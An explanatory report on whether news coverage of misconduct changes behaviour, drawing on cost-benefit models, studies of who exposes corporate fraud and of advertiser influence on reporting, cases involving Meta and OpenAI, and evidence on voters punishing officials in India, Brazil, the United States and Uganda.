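# Does press coverage of corporate misconduct change how companies behave? Evidence from firms, public officials and AI developers

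## How reporting on wrongdoing could change conduct

News organisations often report that a company has broken a law, a rule or its own public promises, or has harmed people in a way most would call wrong. Whether such coverage makes companies behave better is a question in corporate governance, the study of what keeps managers answerable to the people their decisions affect. A newspaper cannot fine a company, vote its shares or dismiss its chief executive, so if coverage changes conduct, it does so because someone who learns of the misconduct can penalise the company. That could be a customer who leaves, an investor who sells, an employee who quits or a regulator who opens a case. When the wrongdoer is a public official, the person who can impose the penalty is often a voter. These people are called the audience in this report.

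In a case from August 2025, Reuters asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about an internal rulebook that allowed its AI chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after receiving the questions but before the story ran, though it left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited the story in a letter to Meta. The company then announced "interim changes", in its spokesperson's words, including limits on the chatbot personas open to minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Later it said it would close its AI characters to teenagers altogether until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI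 character access for minors*. Yet the rules had stayed in place after an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the chatbots flirted with teenagers.

### From misconduct to changed conduct

For reporting to change how companies behave, someone outside the group responsible for the misconduct first has to discover it. This could be an auditor, a regulator, a reporter or an employee who comes across a document. A news organisation then has to decide that the story is worth the work and legal risk, and publish it. The audience has to read it, believe it and care. Enough of them have to act to harm the firm through lost sales, more expensive financing, staff departures or fines. Managers have to conclude that changing the conduct is better for the firm than accepting that harm or merely improving its image. Finally, managers at other firms have to notice and adjust their own plans.

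The process can stop at any of these steps. People tend to overlook the need for the audience to believe the report. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2006) compares an e-mail from an unknown organisation accusing a famous professor of plagiarism with the same accusation in the New York Times. Few readers would believe the e-mail. The steps can also happen out of order. Meta changed its chatbot rules when it received journalists' questions, before the story was published, presumably because its managers could guess how the public would react.

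### A simple cost condition

A rough condition ties the steps together. It is a simplification, and it treats the firm as a single calculating person. The firm refrains from misconduct when

B < d × (F + c × L)

Here B is the gain from the misconduct, d is the chance that it comes to light, F is the legal penalty, c is the chance that the relevant audience hears of the misconduct, and L is the loss that audience then imposes on the firm.

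Suppose B is $50 million, d is 0.2, F is $100 million and L is $200 million. If the audience has an even chance of hearing (c = 0.5), the expected cost is 0.2 × ($100m + $100m) = $40 million, which is less than the gain, so the firm proceeds. If the audience is certain to hear (c = 1), the expected cost rises to 0.2 × ($100m + $200m) = $60 million, and the firm refrains. The expected cost equals the gain at c = 0.75. With these values of d, F and L, coverage can change the firm's decision only if the gain is between $20 million and $60 million. The firm would go ahead for a gain of $70 million even if the audience were certain to hear, while the expected fine alone, $20 million, would deter it if the gain were $15 million.

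The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled the criminal as someone weighing a gain against an expected punishment. Dyck and colleagues apply it to a manager, who refrains if and only if

E(private benefit) < Σ pᵢ × RCᵢ + π × P

The sum runs over every group whose opinion matters to the manager. For each group i, pᵢ is the chance that it hears the news and believes it, and RCᵢ is the reputational cost the manager then suffers with that group. The last term is π, the chance of enforcement, times P, the punishment. The shorter condition treats all the groups as one and assumes that a penalty always follows discovery. The longer one also counts the manager's personal benefit, which may be small compared with the harm to the firm.

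Coverage can change all four terms on the right, and it changed several at once in the case of Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's directors had voted for his very large pay. After the press published the figure in 2003 and even strongly pro-business newspapers condemned it, many of the same directors turned against him and he lost his job. More people knew about the pay (p), and the tone of the articles made it more embarrassing to be associated with it (RC). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, began asking about the exchange's pay practices only after the Wall Street Journal's first story, so the chance of enforcement also rose.

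Companies do make calculations like this. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a page that reprints prize-winning stories from late 2025, describes internal Meta documents about advertisements for scams. Staff estimated that the scam ads with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and they expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the page, leadership decided that the company would act only when regulators were about to. A Meta spokesman denied that this was company policy and said that the documents gave a selective view. The $3.5 billion is revenue rather than profit, so it overstates B.

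In Taiwan, by contrast, regulators told Meta that it would pay $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit on the island, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers. The threat of fines changed Meta's conduct without any audience having to withdraw anything from the company. The improvement was partly local, since staff noted in March 2025 that the revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan had shifted to other countries and that the harm would shift with it.

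A firm can also respond by lowering d. In Japan, Meta's staff repeated the searches that regulators were likely to run in the company's public ad library and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". The spokesman said that ads deleted this way also disappear from the platforms, and that removing them was not misleading.

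### The press as a mechanism of corporate governance

The condition assumes that an audience can take something away and that managers fear losing it. Economists had explained that fear long before they paid much attention to newspapers. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) considered large companies whose shareholders each own small pieces of many firms and so have little reason to watch any one of them. He argued that the main discipline on managers in these companies is the market for their own services. Employers treat a manager's past association with success or failure as information about talent, and set future wages accordingly. Later economists made a similar argument about finance: a firm that has to raise money repeatedly will pay more for it once investors distrust the firm.

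Both arguments hold only if the employer or investor knows what the manager did. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) bases its framework on the difficulty of finding out. Doing so takes time and money, and a small shareholder gains too little from knowing to make the effort worthwhile. The press collects, checks and repackages the information, which makes it quicker and less expensive for everyone to learn. Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, says in its account of the research that reputation restrains managers only if the people they deal with in the future find out what they did.

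In the underlying model, some managers dislike polluting and others do not care. If the public always found out who pollutes, and thought badly of polluters, the indifferent managers might keep the river clean so that people would think they dislike polluting too. They have less reason to do this if the public finds out only sometimes. So the more widely people read the press, the better even indifferent managers should behave.

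Dyck and Zingales describe three ways this pressure works. First, politicians pass or enforce laws because inaction would embarrass them. Second, managers worry about how they look to shareholders and future employers, as Fama argued. Third, managers worry about how they look to society at large, including their neighbours and their own children. Dyck and Zingales emphasise the third and illustrate it with two stories.

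In April 1992 the shareholder activist Robert Monks took out a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that named the directors of Sears, the retailer, and called them its "non-performing assets". Although he had won only 12 percent of the vote in the previous board election, the directors adopted many of his proposals, and Sears shares beat the market by 9.5 percent on the day of the announcement. The advertisement put the same kind of pressure on the directors as press coverage would, even though Monks paid for it.

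In March 1988, American networks broadcast film of a Panamanian tuna boat killing hundreds of dolphins in its nets, and campaigners called for a boycott. In April 1990, Heinz promised to sell only "dolphin-safe" tuna, and its two largest rivals made the same promise within hours. Dyck and Zingales think that Heinz's managers acted partly to protect their public image, because marketing studies found that shoppers would choose ordinary tuna to save a penny. That reading is open to doubt, because restaurant chains and school boards had stopped serving tuna, so companies were losing sales regardless of what supermarket shoppers did.

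### Who is harmed, and who changes

At Sears the people who had suffered were shareholders, who had money in the firm. Harm to people who trade with a firm, whether as customers, investors or suppliers, is counterparty harm. Third-party harm falls on people who do not trade with it, such as the neighbours of a polluting plant. (The dolphins were further outside the market still.)

The difference affects L. Cheated customers have a selfish reason to go elsewhere, and deceived investors have a selfish reason to demand better terms. Dyck and colleagues expect the penalty to be largest where buyers come back often and where the firm needs to raise money soon. The neighbours of a plant have no purchases to withdraw, so any cost to the firm has to come from a regulator, from customers who act on conscience, or from managers who dislike being seen as wrongdoers. If L in the worked example falls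 from $200 million to $50 million, the expected cost at c = 1 is only $30 million, and the firm proceeds no matter how many people read about it.

Meta's scam documents show how a company can sort harms in this way. According to the Reuters stories that the Pulitzer Prizes honoured, Meta told staff in 2022 to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so threaten revenue. It classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Meta earned its revenue from advertisers rather than from the users who lost their savings.

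Press coverage can lead to correction, in which the exposed firm changes its conduct, or deterrence, in which other firms change theirs because they expect that the press could expose them too. Heinz's promise was a correction. Its rivals' promises are harder to count as deterrence, because the boycott covered tuna in general and the rivals were already under the same pressure.

In the cost condition, deterrence depends on what managers expect beforehand, while correction depends on what actually happens. A manager who puts c at 0.5 goes ahead expecting the misconduct to cost $40 million on average. If it comes to light and the whole audience hears, the cost is $300 million, and the firm has a reason to stop if stopping would still avoid some of it. Dyck and colleagues infer that the effect of the press is easiest to see where managers have underestimated it, which is not necessarily where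 it matters most. There are few scandals to count where managers avoid misconduct because they fear reporters.

### Why correlation misleads, and what researchers do about it

A correlation between press coverage and corporate reform would be weak evidence that coverage causes reform. Worse misconduct attracts more reporters and also gives regulators, courts and boards more reason to act, so coverage and reform would rise together even if coverage had no effect.

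Scandals also tend to draw reporters, regulators, legislators and litigants at the same time, which makes the effect of coverage hard to isolate. When Reuters published its first story on Meta's internal documents, the SEC was already investigating the company over ads for financial scams, according to those documents. Afterwards two senators called for enforcement, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued, citing the reporting. If Meta's scam ads now decline, coverage will have caused only some of the official pressure behind the decline. The chatbot case is similar, because Senator Markey first wrote to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, almost two years before the Reuters story.

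Even researchers who study this problem can be tempted to infer cause from a sequence of events. Dyck and Zingales report what they call a small controlled experiment. In January 1999, one of them used his column in the newspaper Corriere della Sera to name the directors of Italy's worst-performing large listed company. Two months later, its chief executive resigned without explanation. But there was no second company for comparison, and the head of the country's worst performer might well have left anyway.

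In a proper experiment, as Zingales told Chicago Booth, researchers would take a sample of violations, trigger news coverage of a random subset and observe what followed. Nobody can do that on any scale, so they rely on three substitutes.

The first method uses an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome of a case only by changing how much coverage it receives. If cases that get extra coverage because of the instrument also end in correction more often, severity cannot be the explanation. In a study of Russian companies, Dyck and colleagues used the early shareholdings of an investment fund that fed stories to foreign reporters. Dyck and Zingales had earlier applied the method across countries. They found that where newspaper circulation was one standard deviation higher, an index of companies' environmental responsiveness was 28 percent of a standard deviation higher, after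 allowing for income and environmental regulation. To try to rule out reverse causation, they predicted circulation from religion and from ethnic and linguistic division, and got similar results. However, religion and ethnic division could also affect how companies treat the environment through schools, politics or trust in government, in which case they would not be valid instruments.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group takes the change in the exposed firms and subtracts the change over the same period in similar firms that nobody exposed. If exposed plants cut their emissions by 12 percent and comparable plants cut theirs by 7 percent, at most 5 percentage points of the cut can be attributed to coverage. The experience of CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, shows why the control group is needed. The fund used to pressure underperforming companies by threatening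 to publish their names. In 1991 it tried a gentler approach without the publicity, and only 2 of its 12 targets reached acceptable agreements. It went back to publishing names the next year. That suggests the threat mattered, but the 1991 companies may have been more stubborn than those of other years. Even with a control group, if the unexposed firms also improve because they fear exposure, the subtraction removes this deterrent effect along with the background trend, and the result understates the effect of coverage.

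An event study uses share prices instead. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If the market rises 1 percent, a share that usually moves in step with it should also rise 1 percent. If the share falls 4 percent, the abnormal return is minus 5 percent, or a loss of $500 million for a company worth $10 billion. Measuring over a day or two excludes most other influences, but it misses part of the loss if traders heard rumours earlier. The loss includes both expected fines and expected reactions from customers and lenders, so researchers have to subtract the legal costs to estimate the reputational penalty. The measured loss is investors' estimate of what the firm will lose, and it can be large even if the company doesn't change its conduct.

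## Which wrongdoing is found out and reported

Researchers can apply these methods only to misconduct that someone has discovered and a news organisation has reported. In the cost condition, d depends on discovery, and c, the chance that the audience hears, depends largely on publication. Both vary widely between companies, often for reasons largely unrelated to how much harm a company did.

### Who discovers it

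Reporters uncover less fraud on their own than the press's reputation as a watchdog suggests. In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) searched nearly 8,000 publications to see whether journalists had been the first to report accounting frauds that the SEC had confirmed. The sample included 263 cases between 1987 and 2002, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the research, *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). In 75 of them, or 29 percent, the press alleged the fraud before the company or the SEC had announced anything.

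Most of those 75 stories repeated allegations that others had already made, such as a stock analyst's published doubts or a shareholder lawsuit. Original reporting from largely non-public sources accounted for just over 10 percent of the 263 cases, fewer than two a year for the entire American press. One of these cases began in the mid-1990s, when Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He rang the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well. Greenberg was the only reporter in the sample with more than one such story.

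Share prices fell by 12.6 percent on average when a story contained new information, and hardly moved when it repeated what was already public. Investors had presumably already read the analyst's note or the lawsuit. Customers and employees rarely read either, so they could still learn something from a repeated story, but share prices are a poor measure of whether they did.

The SEC may publicise mainly the worst frauds, so its cases may not be representative of fraud in general. An SEC official said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Some frauds may therefore be in the sample only because a reporter wrote about them.

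Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a working paper that the Journal of Finance published the following year, started with shareholder lawsuits instead. They collected suits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, then dropped those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

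For each case, the researchers read about 800 articles to work out who started the process that exposed the fraud. This was often someone other than the person the press celebrated. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee journalists called the whistleblower. The companies' own internal controls revealed 64 of the frauds. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) lists who exposed the other 152. The table gives the shares, with decimals from the working paper.

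| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit if a share falls) | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The 13 percent for the media is close to Miller's figure for original reporting, although the two samples differ. The 13 percent may be a little high, because Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited the press when a story cited no source, and they acknowledge that an employee could have secretly tipped off the reporter.

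Weighting the fraud cases by fines and settlements raises the share the media uncovered to 24 percent and slightly lowers the auditors' and the SEC's shares. Career incentives probably explain much of this. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than colleagues at the same publication to move to a better job, but exposing a minor irregularity at an obscure company does little for a journalist's career.

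Employees come across fraud in their ordinary work, so finding it takes them almost no extra effort, but exposing it can badly damage their careers. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly altered their duties. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 45 percent of the employee cases. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had any effect.

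Sometimes one person discovers misconduct and another brings it to wide attention. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, published evidence that many companies had misdated executives' stock options to a day when the share price was more favourable. Few people outside finance would have read his academic study. The Wall Street Journal built on it months later, in 2006 and 2007, and won a Pulitzer Prize, according to his university's Tippie College of Business (2021).

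### What newspapers choose to cover

Miller found that the press favours frauds that interest a broad readership and are inexpensive to investigate. In *When Does Corporate Social Irresponsibility Become News?*, Stäbler and Fischer (2020) measured such selection for misconduct in general, including pollution, corruption and the mistreatment of workers. They identified 1,054 incidents between 2008 and 2014 and checked which of 77 leading outlets in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Britain and France covered each one.

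The number of outlets covering an incident could be 39 percent higher when the brand was strong and well known. It was 80 percent higher when a foreign brand misbehaved in the outlets' home country.

Advertising made outlets less likely to report an incident. In a summary of their paper *Media Bias in Reporting on Corporate Scandals* for the American Marketing Association, Stäbler and Fischer put the chance that an outlet reports an incident at as little as 9.5 percent when the company is a close advertising partner. They describe this as a fall of 45 percent, which implies a chance of about 17 percent without the partnership. Editors at leading German outlets told them that advertising had no influence on reporting.

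A close partnership with one newspaper does not stop its competitors from reporting, so the effect on what the public learns may be smaller than the effect on that newspaper's coverage. The partnership should matter most where readers have few other sources. The sample included only incidents that at least one leading outlet had covered, so Stäbler and Fischer could not count misconduct that all 77 outlets ignored. If obscure companies committed most of that misconduct, the advantage of being unknown is larger than they estimated.

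Car recalls make a cleaner test of advertisers' influence, because the defect is already public and a newspaper can report it without investigating and with little legal risk. Readers want to know whether their car is dangerous, while the manufacturer would prefer no coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* compares American newspapers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014 with each manufacturer's advertising in the same newspaper over the previous two years. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. Readers' interests are unlikely to explain this result, because a newspaper with many car-buying readers would probably attract more car advertising and also print more about recalls.

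Miller, by contrast, found no evidence that advertising revenue affected coverage of accounting fraud, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*. The findings may be compatible, because he had only 75 early press reports to work with and much of the original work came from business publications. Their readers pay for this kind of news, so they lose more by leaving out a fraud than a general newspaper does by leaving out a recall.

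### Who escapes

Suppose a famous consumer brand and a little-known supplier could each gain $30 million from the same misconduct and would do the same harm. The values of d, F and L are the same as in the earlier example. If the brand's audience has a 70 percent chance of hearing about the misconduct, the expected cost is 0.2 × ($100m + 0.7 × $200m) = $48 million, and the brand refrains. If the supplier's audience has a 10 percent chance, the expected cost is 0.2 × ($100m + 0.1 × $200m) = $24 million, and the supplier goes ahead.

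The example probably understates the difference, because reporters also look harder at companies their readers know, which raises d. For the same reason, a famous company can suffer more for a small fault than a supplier does for a serious one. Stäbler and Fischer call the resulting financial consequences unfairly distributed. They found that American share prices reacted only when at least four major US outlets reported an incident, with an average loss of $321 million. But worse incidents attract more outlets, so the loss may come from the severity of the incident rather than from the fourth outlet's report.

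Business customers can also learn about a supplier by inspecting its factories, writing conditions into its contracts and talking to its competitors. These measures protect them against counterparty harms, such as poor goods or false invoices. Customers have much less reason to find out whether the supplier is poisoning a river.

### How AI developers' misconduct comes to light

Several of the groups in the table are absent or less able to expose wrongdoing at AI developers. Short sellers and stock analysts together exposed 28.5 percent of the frauds, but they can do little when a company's shares do not trade, and OpenAI and Anthropic became famous as private companies. Auditors check accounts, which do not show whether an AI model gives dangerous advice.

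Outsiders can mostly observe only what a product does to its users, so victims and their families are one source of stories. To learn about events inside the company, the public depends on employees who talk, leaked documents such as Meta's chatbot rules, or the developers' own disclosures, which first revealed some of the agent incidents of 2026. A company that discloses its own failures can choose the day and the wording, but it may look worse than one that keeps quiet because it gives reporters more to write about.

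Researchers often count AI failures using the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide what to include. Much of the content is news articles, so the database shares the press's bias towards famous companies and stories that are easy to tell. It also depends on the time of very few people. The site credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, nearly six times as many as all the anonymous contributors together. A rise in the yearly count could mean that AI systems caused more harm, that newspapers became more interested in AI, or that the editors worked faster. Comparing developers is harder still, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more newsworthy failures than a little-known one, even if the little-known one is more dangerous.

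### Money between AI companies and newsrooms

News organisations that report on AI developers also take money from them. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties with 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). These ties include licensing deals, in which OpenAI pays to use a publisher's articles. OpenAI then agreed to fund four new local newsrooms at the news company Axios. The year before, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had complained about the "welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money".

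Other payments have gone to local journalism. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes grants and software credits for five metropolitan news organisations, including The Seattle Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. Each received $500,000 to employ an AI fellow for two years. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million and $3 million in credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Tom Rubin, who oversees intellectual property and content at OpenAI, told Axios that the company made these deals as part of its mission and not for commercial reasons. In September OpenAI (2026) announced another programme of tools and training, beginning at two American journalism schools.

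It is unclear whether any of this softens reporting on OpenAI. Research on advertising gives some reason for concern, because an editor who depends on a licence fee has much the same reason to avoid offending the company paying it as one who depends on car advertisements. Newsrooms can also lose the money they depend on. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, but Facebook, now Meta, later wound down most of its share, as CJR noted when OpenAI made its first deals of this kind.

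Critics of the AI industry fund journalism too. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor. The reporter's fellowship came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has also placed fellows at Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI and was among the groups in the story. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

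Tarbell's director replied that the centre never directs coverage, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, and he notes that fellows have written critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view.

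However, a funder can influence the news without changing any article, by paying for a reporter on one subject when the newsroom cannot afford reporters on others. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. The grants probably raise the chance that misconduct by AI developers comes to light, relative to misconduct in industries that no donor worries about. The funding does not show whether a particular story is accurate, and OpenAI's complaint did not dispute the facts of this one.

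### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

Employees of AI developers see much that outsiders cannot, so a company that keeps them quiet makes its wrongdoing much less likely to be discovered. OpenAI had contracts that silenced employees until the press exposed the contracts in May 2024.

Two researchers left OpenAI on 14 May: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its former chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very advanced AI. Three days later Vox published an article by Kelsey Piper about the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to a passage from the article that Willison (2024), a software developer, copied to his blog that day, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their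 vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI gave Vox (2024) a statement about its treatment of staff who declined to sign its exit documents. Piper's sources told her that the statement amounted to a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it did, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A little more than a day after Vox published its article, Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the company had never used the provision, that he had not known about it, that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI was already changing the wording. Vox then published a second article, with company documents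 signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the letter, and that anyone still bound by the agreement would be unable to say so.

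This is a correction, and its timing is hard to explain without the coverage. Altman said the company was already revising its documents, which would explain new wording but hardly a letter to past employees within a week. The pressure seems to have come from staff, who had been raising concerns since the Vox article, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI competes for a small number of researchers and had just lost two of the best known. It also gave up little by making the correction. If it had truly never cancelled anyone's equity, it lost only a threat, which had worked partly because nobody could talk about it.

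California has since given some AI employees more protection. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not protect staff who go to a newspaper, and it offers no reward. In the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, employees came forward more often where they could expect a share of the money, but they did not do so more often after Congress protected their jobs.

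## Officials and voters: the comparison case

The effect of a published story depends on whether its readers can punish the wrongdoer. Researchers have better evidence on this for public officials than for companies. Elections fall on fixed dates, whatever scandals are in the news, and one national government has chosen by lottery whose accounts to inspect. The fixed dates and the lottery both help researchers separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the misconduct's severity.

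### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, asked why some Indian state governments help more than others when harvests fail or floods destroy crops. The wrongdoing here, if any, is neglect. In their model, some politicians always help, some never do, and opportunists help only if it improves their chance of re-election. Voters who learn that the government helped conclude that the incumbent is not one of those who never do. The incumbent wins if

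γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½

Here γ is the share of the population vulnerable to such disasters, σ is turnout among them, s is the share of them who have learned that the government helped, and v is the share of everyone else who support the incumbent for ideological reasons.

Suppose γ is 0.4 and σ is 0.6. If half of the vulnerable know about the help, the incumbent needs 63 percent of the other voters. If newspapers raise the informed share to 80 percent, the incumbent needs only 51 percent. An opportunist therefore gains more from helping where more people read about it, where more of the vulnerable vote, and where the election is close.

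Besley and Burgess compared newspaper circulation with government relief in India's 16 largest states between 1958 and 1992. Where circulation was 1 percent higher, public food distribution was 2.4 percent higher and spending on disaster relief 5.5 percent higher. Governments also responded more to bad harvests where circulation was higher. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median circulation distributed 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. A state's income made no measurable difference.

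Higher newspaper circulation predicted a stronger response only for papers in regional languages, not for those in English or Hindi. This suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run states having more newspaper readers, since general social development would probably have raised the circulation of all three. Regional papers were more likely to cover local disasters, and the people who depended on relief could read them. Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership as an instrument, since papers owned by political parties tended to sell fewer copies. The resulting estimates were even larger. This evidence is less convincing, because a state where parties own many newspapers may also differ in how its politicians hand out relief.

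### Random audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government posted a summary of their findings online and sent it to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in October 2004. In 205 of them, voters could learn the results before the election. The other 168 were audited afterwards, so researchers know how corrupt those mayors were, but voters did not have the audit results when they voted.

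This comes close to the ideal experiment that Zingales described, because a lottery decided which mayors' records became public before the vote.

On average, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower where the audit results came out before the vote, a difference that could easily be chance. But voters reacted in opposite directions depending on what the auditors had found. Where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, publication before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17 percent, and where they had reported three, by almost 14 points. Voters seem to have already assumed some corruption and punished only mayors who turned out to be worse than expected.

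Local radio, the main source of local political news in small Brazilian towns, strengthened voters' reactions to both good and bad audit results. When auditors reported three violations, publication reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in municipalities with one radio station and by about 4 points in those with none. When they found no corruption, publication raised the mayor's chance by 17 points in municipalities with a station.

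These estimates are imprecise. The 7-point figure leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. When they are included, the estimated effect of each extra violation falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant. The government also did not assign radio stations at random, although the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in income, literacy, population density and political competition.

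Opponents also spread the news. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger distributed pamphlets about the audit and showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

A later paper, Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, looked at conduct instead of votes. It found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less than mayors who could not. The difference was larger where people had less access to information, perhaps because other pressures already restrain mayors in their final term where information is plentiful.

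### Newspaper markets and the US Congress

American newspapers write more about a member of the House of Representatives when more of their readers live in that member's district. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, a working paper that the Journal of Political Economy published in 2010, used this to study routine coverage. They measured the fit between newspapers and districts, which they call congruence, as

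Congruence = Σ (newspaper's market share × share of its readers in the district)

In north-western Missouri, 93 percent of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the local congressional district, compared with only 18 percent of the Kansas City Star's. A county where the two papers sold equally well would have a congruence of 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.56. How well newspaper markets match districts is largely accidental, because markets depend on city locations and commuting patterns, while districts depend on population rules and party politics.

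A newspaper whose readers all lived in a congressional district printed roughly 50 more articles a year about the district's representative than a newspaper with almost no readers there. Voters were better at naming a House candidate in areas with high congruence, where local newspapers' readers mostly lived in the same district. The gap between areas with the lowest and highest congruence was about as large as the gap between voters with a grade-school education and those with some college. Congruence had no effect on whether people could name a senator or knew which party controlled the House, so voters in high-congruence areas were not simply more interested in politics.

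Representatives also behaved differently where congruence was higher. Moving from no congruence to perfect congruence was associated with 1.5 more appearances as a witness before congressional committees in each two-year Congress, compared with an average of 3.8. It was also associated with a gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records that was about 25 percent smaller, and with about 10 percent more federal spending per person. But few districts differ by that much. A difference of one standard deviation across districts (0.24) corresponds to about 2.4 percent more spending.

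The spending result is also the least secure. When Snyder and Strömberg looked only at changes caused by redrawn district boundaries, the effect fell to between 3 and 5 percent and was barely distinguishable from chance. They suggest the effect shrank because Congress commits much of its spending years in advance. The result on voters' knowledge held up in the same test.

More federal money for a district is good for its residents but not necessarily for the country. Coverage seems to make representatives more attentive to the people who read about them and can vote for them, which is narrower than making them behave well. Similarly, a firm that responds to its customers could treat them better while continuing to harm others.

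### School grants in Uganda

In Uganda, parents and head teachers could act on press coverage without waiting for an election. The government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil, but *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) reports that the average school received 24 percent of its grant in 1995 and the median school received nothing. Local officials and politicians took most of the rest. The government then began publishing each monthly transfer to the districts in national newspapers and their local-language editions, so that parents and head teachers could demand what the officials owed them. By 2001 the average school received 82 percent.

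Other reforms could have produced much of this improvement. Hubbard (2007) argues this in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, describing the newspaper campaign as one part of a wider overhaul of school funding. Uganda also abolished primary school fees in 1997, and Reinikka and Svensson acknowledge that this affected enrolment.

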